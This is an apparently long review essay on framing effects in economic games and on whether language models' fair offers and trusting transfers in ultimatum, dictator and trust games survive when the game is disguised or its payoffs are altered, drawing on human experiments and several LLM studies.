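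The researchers also asked other people to predict what the players would do, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name. The players' reputations did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected. People who write disguised versions of a game may be just as wrong when they judge a new label to be harmless.

Cronk (2007), in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, tested the effect of giving the game a name with a precise local meaning. Among the Maasai of Kenya, *osotua* (literally "umbilical cord") is a lasting bond between people who help each other in need. Partners ask for and give only what is needed, and a gift does not create a debt. Cronk ran 50 trust games between men from two areas about 15 km apart. Each man started with 100 Kenyan shillings, roughly a day's wage. Half the pairs heard only the standard instructions, and the other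 half also heard "This is an osotua game."

| Average | Standard instructions | With the osotua sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of his money that the first player sent | 38.0% | 30.8% |
| Return that the first player expected, in shillings | 89.6 | 64.0 |
| Share of his available money that the second player returned | 32.5% | 25.5% |

These differences are uncertain. The drop in the first player's transfers could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and the drop in returns is borderline, with p-values of 0.039 and 0.054 in two tests. All three p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction, and two-tailed tests would roughly double them. Cronk also gave the first 25 arrivals the standard instructions and the next 25 the osotua sentence, instead of assigning participants at random.

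Under the standard instructions, men who sent more expected more back, as investors would. With the osotua sentence, that link was no longer statistically significant, and second players returned a larger share to men who had sent less. Cronk concludes that the lower transfers do not indicate lower trust, because the osotua sentence moved play away from investment and towards need and obligation. The same transfer seems to have meant something different in the two versions, even though the payoffs were identical.

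### What players expect, or which norm applies

A name could affect behaviour by changing what players expect of each other. Take the prisoner's dilemma that Robinson and Burden used, in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. A player with α = β = 0.6 in the Fehr–Schmidt formula values defecting against a cooperator at 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2, which is less than the 3 she gets if both cooperate. But cooperating with a defector is worth −3 to her, compared with 1 if both defect. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, she cooperates when

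3p − 3(1 − p) > 2p + 1(1 − p)

which holds when p is above 0.8. If "Community Game" raises her estimate from 0.7 to 0.9, she switches from defecting to cooperating, although her preferences are the same.

Expectations can explain the lower offers in the sale as well. Hoffman and colleagues suppose that a proposer with a pie of M chooses the offer X that maximises

u(M − X) × F(X)

where u is the value she places on the money she keeps and F(X) is her estimate of the probability that the responder accepts. Suppose that she values each dollar equally and is sure that the responder will accept $5. If she thinks an offer of $3 has a 60% chance when the task is to divide money, it is worth 7 × 0.6 = $4.20 to her, so she offers $5. If she thinks buyers are less easily offended and puts the chance at 90%, offering $3 is worth $6.30, and she offers that.

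The other explanation is that the story changes which norm people think applies. Many people think it is acceptable for a seller to charge what a buyer will pay, but greedy to take most of a sum that belongs to two people. A proposer who follows these norms would offer less when the game is described as a sale, even if she were certain that the responder would accept any offer.

Both explanations fit the ultimatum game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, because in all three a player's earnings can depend on what someone else does. In the dictator game the recipient makes no choice, so the dictator has no behaviour to predict. If a new name still changes how much dictators give, it must have changed what they want or what they think is right.

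Dreber and co-authors used this argument in 2013. They varied the name of a dictator game in three large experiments, one on a university campus and two online with stakes of about a dollar. The name had no detectable effect (p-values of 0.42, 0.57 and 0.86). *Framing effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Dictator Game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2020) later reported that framing changed behaviour in the first game but not in the second. The evidence on names therefore favours expectations as the explanation. People seem to treat "Community Game" as information about the other player, which no longer matters when that player has no decision to make.

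Earning the role, however, did change what dictators gave. In the dictator version of the sale, Hoffman and colleagues found that sellers gave significantly less when they had earned their position in the quiz (p = 0.01). Only 4% of those sellers gave $4, and none gave $5. Their gifts could not be rejected, so a natural explanation is a norm that people may keep more of what they have earned.

Hoffman and colleagues preferred another explanation, that a dictator may still worry about what the experimenter thinks of her even though the recipient cannot punish her. They therefore ran dictator games, with the ordinary task of dividing $10, in which nobody could find out who had given what. Each dictator opened an envelope inside a large cardboard box, took as many of the ten $1 bills as she wanted and replaced them with blank slips of paper. Two of every fourteen envelopes contained only blank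 slips, so a recipient who got nothing could not tell whether a dictator had been selfish. About two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, and only four gave $3 or more.

The authors conclude that generosity in these games comes mostly from concern about other people's opinions. That seems too strong as an argument against norms, since observers can only disapprove of a dictator if they have some standard for what she should have given. The elaborate secrecy may also have suggested to participants that the experimenters expected them to keep the money. Still, the experiment shows a limit of the dictator game as a test. Dictators don't need to predict how the recipient will behave, but they may still consider what others will think of them.

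### Preferences over words

The Fehr–Schmidt formula assumes that people care only about outcomes, meaning who ends up with how much. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) argue in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* that people also care about the words that describe an action, especially words with a moral meaning. On this view, keeping $80 can be worth less to someone when the instructions call it "less fair", even if everyone's payoff is unchanged.

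Some of the evidence against outcome-based theories comes from changing the players' options rather than the wording. In an experiment by John List, dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and a dictator could give up to $5. About 70% gave something, and many gave $2.50. When List also allowed dictators to take $1 from the recipient, giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20% took the dollar. Someone who cares only about outcomes, and prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing, should still prefer it when taking $1 is also allowed.

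Their review also describes an ultimatum experiment by Eriksson and colleagues. Responders turned down offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". Only the wording differed, and both phrases described the same act with the same consequences. A responder already knows what each choice will pay, so the effect is hard to attribute to a prediction about the other player. Eriksson and colleagues attributed it to a change in what people saw as morally right.

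Wording can affect how people play the dictator game too. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with six versions of the game that differed only in the labels for the actions. People were less willing to give when giving was labelled "boost" than when it was labelled "donate". This need not contradict Dreber's results, because "donate" may carry a stronger moral judgement than the name of a game does.

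Capraro and colleagues then tried to predict such effects from the text of the instructions. They collected 61 sets of dictator game instructions from 12 articles and asked GPT-4 to estimate how positively people in the relevant country would rate each action, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Their predictor is

ΔS = S(half) − S(zero), if S(all) ≤ S(half)

ΔS = [S(all) + S(half)] / 2 − S(zero), otherwise

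where S(zero), S(half) and S(all) are the ratings for giving nothing, half and everything. If the wording makes giving nothing a 3, giving half a 5.5 and giving everything a 5, ΔS is 2.5. A higher value should go with more sharing, and the authors conclude that the ratings help explain behaviour beyond what the payoffs explain. But GPT-4 may have read some of these experiments during training, in which case its ratings could partly reflect the published results.

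Other changes of wording have less reliable effects. In a "take" version of the dictator game, the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take. Taking $6 of the recipient's $10 leaves the same final amounts as giving her $4 out of $10. Capraro and colleagues cite experiments in which people left the recipient more in the take version, and several others in which they did not. *Charitable Giving*, a paper on how framing affects donations, also calls the earlier evidence ambiguous.

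In *Mine or Ours*, Bergh and Wichardt (2022) found that minor variations in dictator game instructions changed how participants understood the task. Participants transferred less when they saw it more as generous giving, perhaps because giving generously implies owning the money. Detemple asked participants how they saw the dictator and trust games, and found that people who had played the same game saw it very differently. Their perceptions also depended on the order in which they played the games, and were correlated with how they behaved.

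Some people supply their own story. Cronk mentions Orma participants in Kenya who played a game about contributing to a common fund and spontaneously called it *harambee*, the Swahili word for local fundraising projects. The researcher who ran the experiment thought that recognising a familiar institution in the game made them more trusting.

### The standard for judging a model

When a model offers $50 in the textbook ultimatum game and $30 as a seller, its offer changes in the same direction as people's offers did. The change alone is therefore not evidence that the model had memorised the textbook answer and failed to recognise the game in its new form. It does not rule out memorisation either, because the experiments on sales and on the "Community Game" are also famous, and a model may have learned from them how people behave under those stories.

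How much the story changes people's choices depends on the game. Dreber's experiments suggest that merely renaming a dictator game should leave the average unchanged, so a large shift would be surprising. Rewording an ultimatum game as a sale should produce at least some shift. A model that gives the same answer under every story is therefore not behaving as people do, even if its answers look principled.

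The size of a change matters as much as its direction. Together, the sale wording and the earned role roughly halved the share of human proposers who offered $4 or more. That is a large effect, but much smaller than GPT-4's almost complete switch between the business and friend stories. Different people played each version, so the human figures show how a group's average changes, not whether any one person is consistent. Researchers can give a single model both versions in fresh sessions, and should compare the shift in its average with the shift between groups of people who played the same game with the same change of wording.

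## Do fair splits and trusting transfers survive a disguise?

In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) made an early attempt to put the dictator and ultimatum games into everyday stories. They paid online workers to write stories and had a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 write more. The workers had to imagine someone with something to share, such as a cake, and explain why that person could decide how to divide it. They then wrote one continuation in which a second person can refuse the offer, which makes the story an ultimatum game, and another in which she is certain to accept it, which makes it a dictator game.

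Each story ended with three possible offers, which for the cake were half, a tenth and nine-tenths of it. This format makes stories about very different goods equally easy to score, but it is coarse. Someone who wants to give 28%, the human average in dictator games, has to choose between a tenth and a half. Half is also the middle amount, so it may attract a model that avoids extremes.

Three contractors checked 400 of GPT-3's stories against a list of questions and found that only 115 described the intended game. In 48% of the stories the proposer had no authority to divide the item, in 44% no offer favoured the proposer, and in 40% nothing was divided. The workers did better, with 101 of 118 stories accepted, partly because Chan and colleagues first corrected their stories by hand. In an earlier batch, five raters rejected 64% of the workers' stories and about 80% of GPT-3's.

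Some faulty stories also passed. When Chan and colleagues answered the same questions for a small sample, they disagreed with the contractors on 28% of the dictator and ultimatum stories. A later check of 15 accepted stories found an error in one (7%).

Even a story that passes every check can add reasons to be generous that the textbook version lacks. Chan and colleagues present one of GPT-3's stories as a particularly good fit for the dictator game. In it, wealthy Charles wants to help Jeremy, a childhood friend in financial trouble, by sharing his money with him. A model that chooses a generous offer may only be continuing the story consistently.

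Chan and colleagues turned the stories into multiple-choice questions for GPT-3 models of different sizes. Among the models OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, the larger ones were more likely to choose an equal split as dictators and to reject a stingy offer as receivers.

The rejections are hard to interpret because, unlike in the standard ultimatum game, the proposer kept his share even if the receiver refused and got nothing. Chan and colleagues chose this rule, which economists call the impunity game, because they struggled to write convincing reasons for the proposer to lose anything when she refused. If he offers $20 out of $100, accepting leaves her $60 behind him and refusing leaves her $80 behind. Inequity aversion therefore cannot explain a refusal, whatever the value of α. A model's refusals may reflect a concern for the receiver's dignity, or they may come from applying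 the familiar rule that people reject unfair offers, in a game where rejection does not reduce the proposer's share.

The dictator results give some evidence against simple recall. Larger GPT-3 models without instruction training were not fairer than smaller ones, although they should remember more of their training text. The tendency toward equal splits therefore seems to come from instruction training. The largest model also made far fewer equal offers when Chan and colleagues told it to act as a game theorist, so it could produce the selfish answer but did not by default.

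This evidence is weak because models without instruction training may simply be bad at answering multiple-choice questions. Chan and colleagues also had no textbook version for comparison, so they could not tell whether the stories raised or lowered giving. The stories removed the game's name, replaced its labels and added a plot at once. Even with a textbook version, they would have needed intermediate versions to find out which of these changes mattered.

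*Prompting Fairness* (Henry, 2024) changed the characters instead. GPT-3.5 Turbo divided $100 in 70 rounds and gave exactly $50 in 56 of them. It gave a different amount only when the prompt assigned it a character, either a human resources executive or a rancher, and described the recipient as needy or as a millionaire. As with Charles and Jeremy, these details changed who needed the money, so the unequal splits don't show that the equal split depended on the textbook wording.

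### Rewording the request

Einwiller and colleagues changed much less. They wrote their ten versions of the dictator game by hand, because a model-generated paraphrase might alter the meaning. In one version, they tell the model that it has $10 and ask it to "decide how to distribute them between you and a participant". This version does not name the game or tell a story, although the word "participant" still suggests an experiment.

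The equal split depended on the wording more in some models than in others. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku were steady. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most sensitive, and the share it kept changed sharply with small differences in the request. Grok 3 mini was also erratic, as was Mixtral 8x7B to a lesser degree.

Einwiller and colleagues show the spread of each model's answers in plots that combine all ten wordings. The difficulty is that two very different models can produce the same plot. Suppose that one model always gives $5 under five of the wordings and always gives $10 under the other five. A second model ignores the wording and picks $5 or $10 at random each time. Both give $5 about half the time and $10 about half the time, but only the first depends on the wording. The following identity separates the two cases:

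total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the averages of the wordings

For the first model, the variance within a wording is zero and the variance between wordings is 6.25. For the second, almost all of the 6.25 is variance within wordings. Einwiller and colleagues do not report this breakdown, but they say that Gemini's answers changed with the wording, so at least part of its spread is between wordings. For Grok and Mixtral, the spread could be mostly random.

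The researchers also replaced dollars with other currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice, and DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku still gave about half. With water and rice, the models may consider how much the other player needs them. But "BTC" and "Bitcoin" are two names for the same currency, and Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC". A preference over outcomes alone cannot produce that difference.

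DeepSeek-V3 justified its equal splits more than its unequal ones, using more words such as "because" and "therefore". But these justifications are equally consistent with the model recalling an answer and with it applying a rule.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also uses several equivalent wordings of the dictator game, with totals from $5 to $15. It allows only whole dollars, so a model that always gives half has to choose between $3 and $4 when the total is $7. Odd totals are a simple way to rule out the familiar equal split without inventing a new story.

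Rewording a game can show that a model's choice depends on the wording, as it did for Gemini, but it is less informative when the choice stays the same. Every version still involves dividing money with another person, so the rule "split equally" fits all of them, and a model that remembers the experiment could recognise it in any of them.

### Leaving out the name, and adding reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) left out the name of the game, which is an obvious clue. Their dictator game prompt begins "You are participating in a game." The model has 100 points, its partner has none, and the model decides how many to give. They also tell the model that everything else, including any future interaction, is uncertain.

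The prompt leaves out the game's name but still presents it as an experiment. A system message tells the model that it is taking part in a study and should read the experiment instructions carefully. The prompt is therefore an unnamed textbook version, not a disguised one.

Li and Shirado tested four pairs of models, with 100 runs for each model. Each pair has a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, and a model that answers without them. The table gives the average share of the points each model gave away, with the standard deviation in brackets.

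| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 49.6% (4.0) | o1: 42.0% (18.3) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 47.3% (10.2) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 29.7% (18.8) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 48.8% (4.3) | DeepSeek-R1: 27.6% (4.2) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 41.0% (9.6) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking: 32.1% (5.4) |

Three of the four models without reasoning gave away close to half the points, and GPT-4o split them equally in 99 of its 100 runs. An equal split therefore does not require the words "dictator game". But Li and Shirado did not test a version that named the game, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the name would have changed the results.

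Reasoning lowered giving in all four pairs, by 15% to 43% of the original amount. Li and Shirado call this "calculated greed", a phrase from a 2012 experiment in which people who decided faster contributed more to a group. But the reasoning models are not greedy by human standards. People give 28% on average, and only DeepSeek-R1 gave less, by less than one percentage point. Reasoning mostly brought the models closer to the human average in this game.

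o1 and DeepSeek-R1 arrived at their averages in different ways. o1 gave nothing in 16 of its 100 runs. It probably gave exactly half in the other 84, because that would produce the average of 42.0% and the standard deviation of 18.3 points shown in the table. DeepSeek-R1 gave a little over a quarter in most runs.

Recall of published results could explain both patterns, because o1's two answers are the best known in the literature and DeepSeek-R1's average almost equals the human one. Calculation could also produce them, because under these payoffs giving reduces the giver's points and earns nothing back. Removing the game's name does not show which explanation is right, since a reasoning model can identify the experiment from its rules.

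OpenAI trained o1 and GPT-4o separately, so they may differ in more than reasoning. Claude gives the cleanest comparison because Li and Shirado used the same model and only switched on its extended thinking, which lowered its average from 41% to 32%.

They also added reasoning steps to GPT-4o in a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and keeps them all or puts them all into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among the players, so a contributor gets back only 50 of her own 100 points, but everyone does better if all four contribute than if none do. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of runs when it answered in a single step and in 33% when it had to write out fifteen steps.

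This is better evidence that reasoning causes the decline, because the underlying model stayed the same. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and one five-step sequence ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", an aim the original prompt never stated. Reasoning may therefore make a model more selfish by adding a goal as well as by working out the consequences of each choice.

A model that splits equally is not necessarily generous in other games. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them all to a partner, who would receive 200. DeepSeek-V3 gave them away in only 3 of 100 runs, although it gave almost half in the dictator game, where gifts were not doubled. The learned-norm account easily explains this, because the dictator game has an option that matches "split equally" and the prisoner's dilemma does not. But the partner also chose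 whether to give in the prisoner's dilemma, so DeepSeek-V3 may have been guarding against exploitation.

None of these experiments included a standard ultimatum offer by a model. Bin Tareaf tested one, using a new cover story with the same payoffs.

### Hiding the tripling in the trust game

The trust game is harder to disguise than a game about splitting money because the experimenter triples the amount one player sends to the other. People split money every day, but transfers between strangers rarely triple. A prompt that includes this rule still points to the trust game, even if it leaves out the game's name and the roles of sender and receiver.

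A disguised trust game needs an ordinary reason for the money to grow, such as farming. Suppose Mara has ten sacks of grain but no land, and Tom has a field but no grain. Each sack she sends him yields three at harvest, and he then decides how many to give back. If she sends five, he harvests fifteen. If he returns six, she ends with eleven and he has nine. This matches a trust game in which the sender starts with $10 and the receiver starts with nothing. If both players start with $10 in the textbook version, Tom also needs ten sacks and a reason he can't sow them, such as having milled them into flour.

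The harvest story has other problems. Tom has to sow and reap, so he may deserve a larger share than a receiver who did nothing. A model that has him return only four sacks may be letting him keep more for his work. Tom also owns the field, which raises the same question of ownership as the kiln did. And a harvest takes months and can fail, while the sacks Mara keeps are safe, so she might send less because she worries about the weather, even if she trusts Tom.

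In a better version, a public farm sows the grain for free and delivers the crop to Tom. The yield is certain, and Mara and Tom sell all their grain on the same day at the same price. As with the kiln, the textbook prompt then needs matching sentences stating that the tripling is certain and requires no effort from the receiver.

Tripling the transfer may itself be a clue to the game, but changing the multiplier only in the farm story would also change the incentives. When the transfer triples, the sender gains from sending a dollar if the receiver returns more than a third of what he gets. When it quadruples, he only has to return more than a quarter, so sending is a better bet. Researchers can separate the two effects by running both the textbook version and the farm story with both multipliers. They can then measure the effect of the story by comparing the two versions at the same multiplier,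 and test whether the model responds to the incentive by comparing the two multipliers within a version.

### Trust games that keep the usual story

It is unclear whether language models still make trusting transfers when the trust game is disguised. Five papers published between 2024 and 2025 change the players, the options or the wording, but each either keeps the usual story or drops part of the game, so none contains a proper disguised version. One may exist elsewhere in the large literature on language models.

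In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and several older or smaller models choose how much of $10 to send to another player, who would receive triple that amount. Each model played as 53 fictional people with different names, ages and jobs, and wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average.

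They then kept the story but changed the rules, removing the receiver's option to return money. This separates trust from generosity, because a sender who expects nothing back has no reason to send money out of trust.

| Average amount sent | Return possible | No return possible |
|---|---|---|
| People | $6.00 | $3.60 |
| GPT-4 | $6.90 | $6.30 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do, and both did send less when they could get nothing back. But people sent 40% less, while GPT-4 sent 9% less, a drop that was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 in a one-tailed test). GPT-4 would therefore have sent most of the money that looks like trust even with no chance of a return.

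These transfers do not equalise the outcome either. If the receiver starts with nothing, a sender who gives $2.50 leaves both players with $7.50. At GPT-4's average of $6.30, the sender keeps $3.70 and the receiver gets $18.90. An inequity-averse sender would not give that much, but other motives could explain it. A sender who wants the largest total sends all $10, and one who gives away half of what she has sends $5. The average combines 53 characters, so it could easily reflect a mixture of these motives.

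Stating the receiver's gender had a surprisingly large effect on GPT-4's transfers, even though it changed no payoffs. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more than usual when the receiver was described as a woman and $0.21 less when described as a man. This gap of $0.76 is larger than the $0.60 by which transfers fell when the rules made a return impossible.

Xie and colleagues came closest to changing the story when they offered a choice between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better result. The chance came from a gamble in one version and from a person who might repay the player's trust in the other. The player's own prospects were the same in both. GPT-4 took the risk 21% of the time with the gamble and 72% of the time with the person, compared with 29% and 54% in human experiments. GPT-4 shifted in the same direction as people, but about twice as far. The two versions are not structurally identical,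 because the second adds a person whose payoff also depends on the choice.

When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4 to think step by step in this trust game, its average transfer rose by only $0.02. This need not conflict with Li and Shirado's results. GPT-4 already wrote out its reasons in the ordinary version, so the instruction may have added little. Sending money can also be profitable in a trust game, unlike in a dictator game.

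There is less evidence on whether models return money in trust games. Xie and colleagues ran a repeated trust game in which the receiver usually returned more than the sender had sent in 14 of 16 pairs of GPT-4 players and 10 of 16 pairs of GPT-3.5 players. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that models repaid trust very differently from people when the game was repeated. Neither result shows how a receiver would behave if the same game were presented as a different story.

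Two other papers show how little the wording usually changes. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) calls the players "sender" and "receiver", gives each of them $10 and says that the transfer triples. *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (2024) gives the players personal names and adds a banker, who receives the first player's money and pays the second player three times as much. The banker is there to make the rules clearer to the models, not to hide the game. The study also asks each model to predict how much the first player would pass on, rather than to choose an amount itself.

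Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, moved furthest from the experimental wording. In two of their twelve questions, the other player asks the model for money, up to $10 in the smallest version, and says he can give back up to two or five times the amount. Neither question mentions an experiment, a sender or a tripled transfer. But both also omit where the extra money comes from, what the other player keeps and whether the model has $10 to begin with. The model can't work out the payoffs without these details, so this is not a trust game in disguise. The request also resembles a get-rich-quick offer, so a model might refuse because the offer looks fraudulent.

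Buyl and colleagues scored each answer from 0% to 100%, where 100% is the most trusting answer. In the $10 versions, GPT-4o averaged 79%, DeepSeek-V3 75% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 58%. Each model answered each question once. The averages cover twelve questions, of which only two resemble a trust game. The other ten include a prisoner's dilemma and three loans at 10% interest. A model could send nothing in both trust-game questions and still score 83% by giving the most trusting answer to the other ten.

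## Do models still reject unfair offers when the game is disguised or altered?

A responder who turns down $20 out of $100 gives up money to avoid an unequal outcome. If a model does the same under an unfamiliar story, or changes its answer sensibly when refusing becomes profitable, memory is less likely to explain its answers. Few researchers have tested this. Chan and colleagues put responders into everyday stories, but in their version the proposer lost nothing when the responder refused. Dong and colleagues used 40 alternative scenarios for each of their games, but in their sample ultimatum scenarios the model makes the offer and a collaborator answers it.

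The most detailed evidence comes from SILICA, Bin Tareaf's August 2026 audit of twelve small open-weight models. For each of several kinds of game, the audit tested whether a model follows the payoffs it is given or the result recorded in the literature.

### Four versions of the ultimatum game

Bin Tareaf's textbook version follows the standard rules, with 100 points to divide. His new-story version changes the cover story and the names of the actions but keeps the payoffs. Another version changes the surface details and shifts the numbers. In the changed-payoff version, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points.

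A difference between the textbook and new-story versions can only come from the story, and the version with shifted numbers then shows whether changing the numbers has any further effect. The changed-payoff version is deliberately a different game, in which a selfish responder refuses any offer below 40. It tests whether the model's behaviour changes too.

Bin Tareaf reports the new-story and shifted-number results in a supplementary table and does not discuss rejections under either version in the article. Neither version could reliably identify a rejection threshold, because responders saw only the offers their own model proposed. He gave responders a controlled set of offers only in the textbook and changed-payoff versions. The audit therefore provides much more evidence about altered payoffs than about disguise, and it remains unknown whether these models would refuse the same offers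 under a new story.

### Why the responders need a fixed list of offers

In the original design, the same model played proposer and responder. If a model always offered half, the responder received only equal splits, so the experiment couldn't show how it would respond to a low offer. This was a serious problem in the altered game, where only a narrow range of offers is informative.

Suppose a model has learned that people refuse offers below about 30% of the pie, and it does the same. In the altered game, it would refuse an offer of 20 and accept one of 45. So would a model that compares the offer with the 40 points. The two models would respond differently only to offers between 30 and 40, which the first would accept and the second would refuse. In the original design, seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range.

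Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed schedule of offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each offer, so that every model faced the same decisions, including three offers from the range that matters. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had already done something similar in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022). They gave responders every whole offer from 0 to 10 and repeated the exercise with 10,000 pairs of names. The smaller models they tested accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate.

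Wang and colleagues asked a single question about the smallest acceptable amount. This cannot reveal whether a model would accept or refuse every real offer, because such a model would still give a number. *Sparks of Rationality* presents responders with every whole-dollar offer below half the pot but no equal splits, so a model that refuses everything would look like one with a strict sense of fairness.

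The schedule separates calculation from memory only if the model's memorized answer reflects how people behave. A model that instead repeats the standard game-theory answer, which is to accept any positive offer, is wrong at every offer below 40, not just those between 30 and 40.

Bin Tareaf also computed the share of decisions that fit the altered payoffs. He classed a model as following the payoffs if this share was 0.70 or more, as following the script if it was 0.30 or less, and as mixed if it was in between. The next table shows this share for five perfectly regular patterns, with acceptance counted as correct at 40.

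| Pattern in the altered game | Share of decisions that fit the payoffs |
|---|---|
| Reject up to 37, accept from 40 | 1.00 |
| Reject up to 30, accept from 33 | 0.78 |
| Reject up to 25, accept from 30 | 0.67 |
| Reject everything | 0.67 |
| Accept everything | 0.33 |

A model that refuses every offer scores the same as one that applies a typical human threshold, even though only the second model's decisions depend on the offer. This happens because six of the nine offers in the schedule are worth refusing. Bin Tareaf recognises that blanket refusal can earn a high score, so he bases his conclusions on where each threshold lies.

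### What the twelve models did

R1-Distill, the one reasoning-trained model, came closest to the selfish prediction. In the altered game it rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Its decisions fit the payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a median of 61% across the models.

Bin Tareaf's published thresholds appear to mark the highest offer that a model still usually rejects. He gives 37 as the threshold that the altered payoffs require, and 30 as the threshold of a model that rejects 30 and accepts 33. The smallest offer a model would accept lies between its threshold and the next offer on the schedule. The table below follows this reading, and a dash marks a figure that the article's text does not state.

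| Model | Average offer it made | Highest offer rejected, textbook game | Highest offer rejected, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 20 | – | 37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49 | no threshold | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | accepted everything | accepted everything |
| Phi-3 | 49 | – | no clear threshold |
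| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | – | no clear threshold |
| Gemma-2 | 22 | rejected nearly everything | no change in threshold |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50 | rejected nearly everything | no change in threshold |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | – | no change in threshold |

According to the text, three models kept the same threshold. They are not named, but the last three rows list the only models not otherwise accounted for.

Bin Tareaf concludes that one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, set its threshold where the incentive required. Qwen2.5-7B arguably did too. He counts it among the models that moved part of the way, but a responder who can get 40 by refusing earns the same by accepting or rejecting an offer of 40. A cut-off at 40 is therefore as profitable as R1-Distill's, unless Qwen2.5-7B's answers to nearby offers were very mixed.

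Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B rejected fewer offers even though rejecting had become more profitable. The drop was large for Qwen2.5-14B, from 33 to 10, so it now accepted 20 points when rejecting would have brought 40. Selfishness doesn't easily explain this, and neither does a remembered human threshold, which should have stayed near 30.

Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers. (Nine offers with twenty games each make 180, so the total implies three passes through the schedule, which the article does not explain.) In the altered game, accepting every offer on the schedule earns an average of 9.4 points less per game than the best responses. Bin Tareaf treats the model's uniform acceptance as a failure to respond to the situation, and it may be, but a model that repeated the theorists' advice to accept any positive offer would do the same. So would a responder trying to maximize the two players'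 combined earnings, which total 100 points after an acceptance and only 40 after a rejection.

Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5-7B have the opposite problem. Gemma-2 offers 22 points on average and rejects nearly every offer in the textbook game, so it would turn down its own proposals. Qwen1.5-7B offers half and rejects half. People are usually more consistent between the two roles. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a theoretical paper on why people reject offers, predicts that people avoid making offers they would refuse themselves. It cites experiments in which responders were more likely to reject offers lower than they would have made themselves.

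### How stable are the offers?

The models' average offers also depend on how the prompt presents the game. Bin Tareaf separates changes in how the same information is presented from changes that add something, such as a selfish persona or moral language. Across the audit, the presentational changes include listing two actions in the opposite order, formatting a persona as bullet points or a table, and giving the players names instead of letters.

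With changes of this kind, Qwen3-8B's average offer spanned a range of 0.48 of the pie, and Qwen3-4B's a range of 0.49. Qwen3-4B had offered exactly half in every baseline run, so at least one new format moved its average by about a quarter of the pie or more. Its equal split therefore depended heavily on the layout. The offers of Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B did not change.

Each changed format had only two runs of 50 games, too few for a statistical test, and Bin Tareaf presents these shifts as descriptive. They are still too large to ignore, because a new layout alone can move Qwen3-4B's offer by 25 points. If a new story had lowered the offer that much, a researcher might have concluded that the model failed to recognise the game.

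### Did Qwen3-32B remember its threshold?

Bin Tareaf calls Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised boundary. It showed no threshold in the textbook game, which presumably means it accepted nearly every offer. In the altered game it rejected offers of 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing would have earned it 7 and 3 points more, respectively. This threshold is close to the 30% at which people start to refuse, and he infers that it came from the literature rather than the payoffs.

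The inference assumes that a model which worked out its answer would care only about its own points. The Fehr–Schmidt formula shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose that the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, as in the textbook game. (The article gives the responder's 40 points but does not state what the proposer receives.) A responder who accepts an offer y below 50 ends up 100 − 2y points behind, so accepting is worth

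y − α(100 − 2y)

If she rejects, she has 40 points and the proposer has none. She is now 40 points ahead, and rejecting is worth

40 − 40β = 40(1 − β)

She accepts when the first value is at least as large as the second. Setting them equal and solving for y gives her acceptance threshold:

T = [40(1 − β) + 100α] / (1 + 2α)

Replacing the 40 with 0 gives the threshold in the textbook game, 100α / (1 + 2α).

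A responder with α = 0 and β = 0.2 does not mind being behind, so she accepts every offer in the textbook game. In the altered game, rejecting gives her 40 points and leaves the other player with nothing. She dislikes being ahead, so she values that outcome at only 40 × 0.8 = 32 points. She therefore rejects 30 and accepts 33, as Qwen3-32B did. Any β from about 0.18 to just under 0.25 produces the same pattern.

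Generosity is quite different from a dislike of inequality, but it also predicts the supposedly memorised threshold from the altered payoffs. Accepting 33 gives the responder 7 points fewer than rejecting, but it gives the proposer 67 points he would otherwise lose. If she values each of his points at 12% of her own, accepting 33 is worth 33 + 0.12 × 67, or about 41, which is more than the 40 she gets by rejecting. Accepting 30 is worth only 30 + 0.12 × 70, or about 38, so she rejects it.

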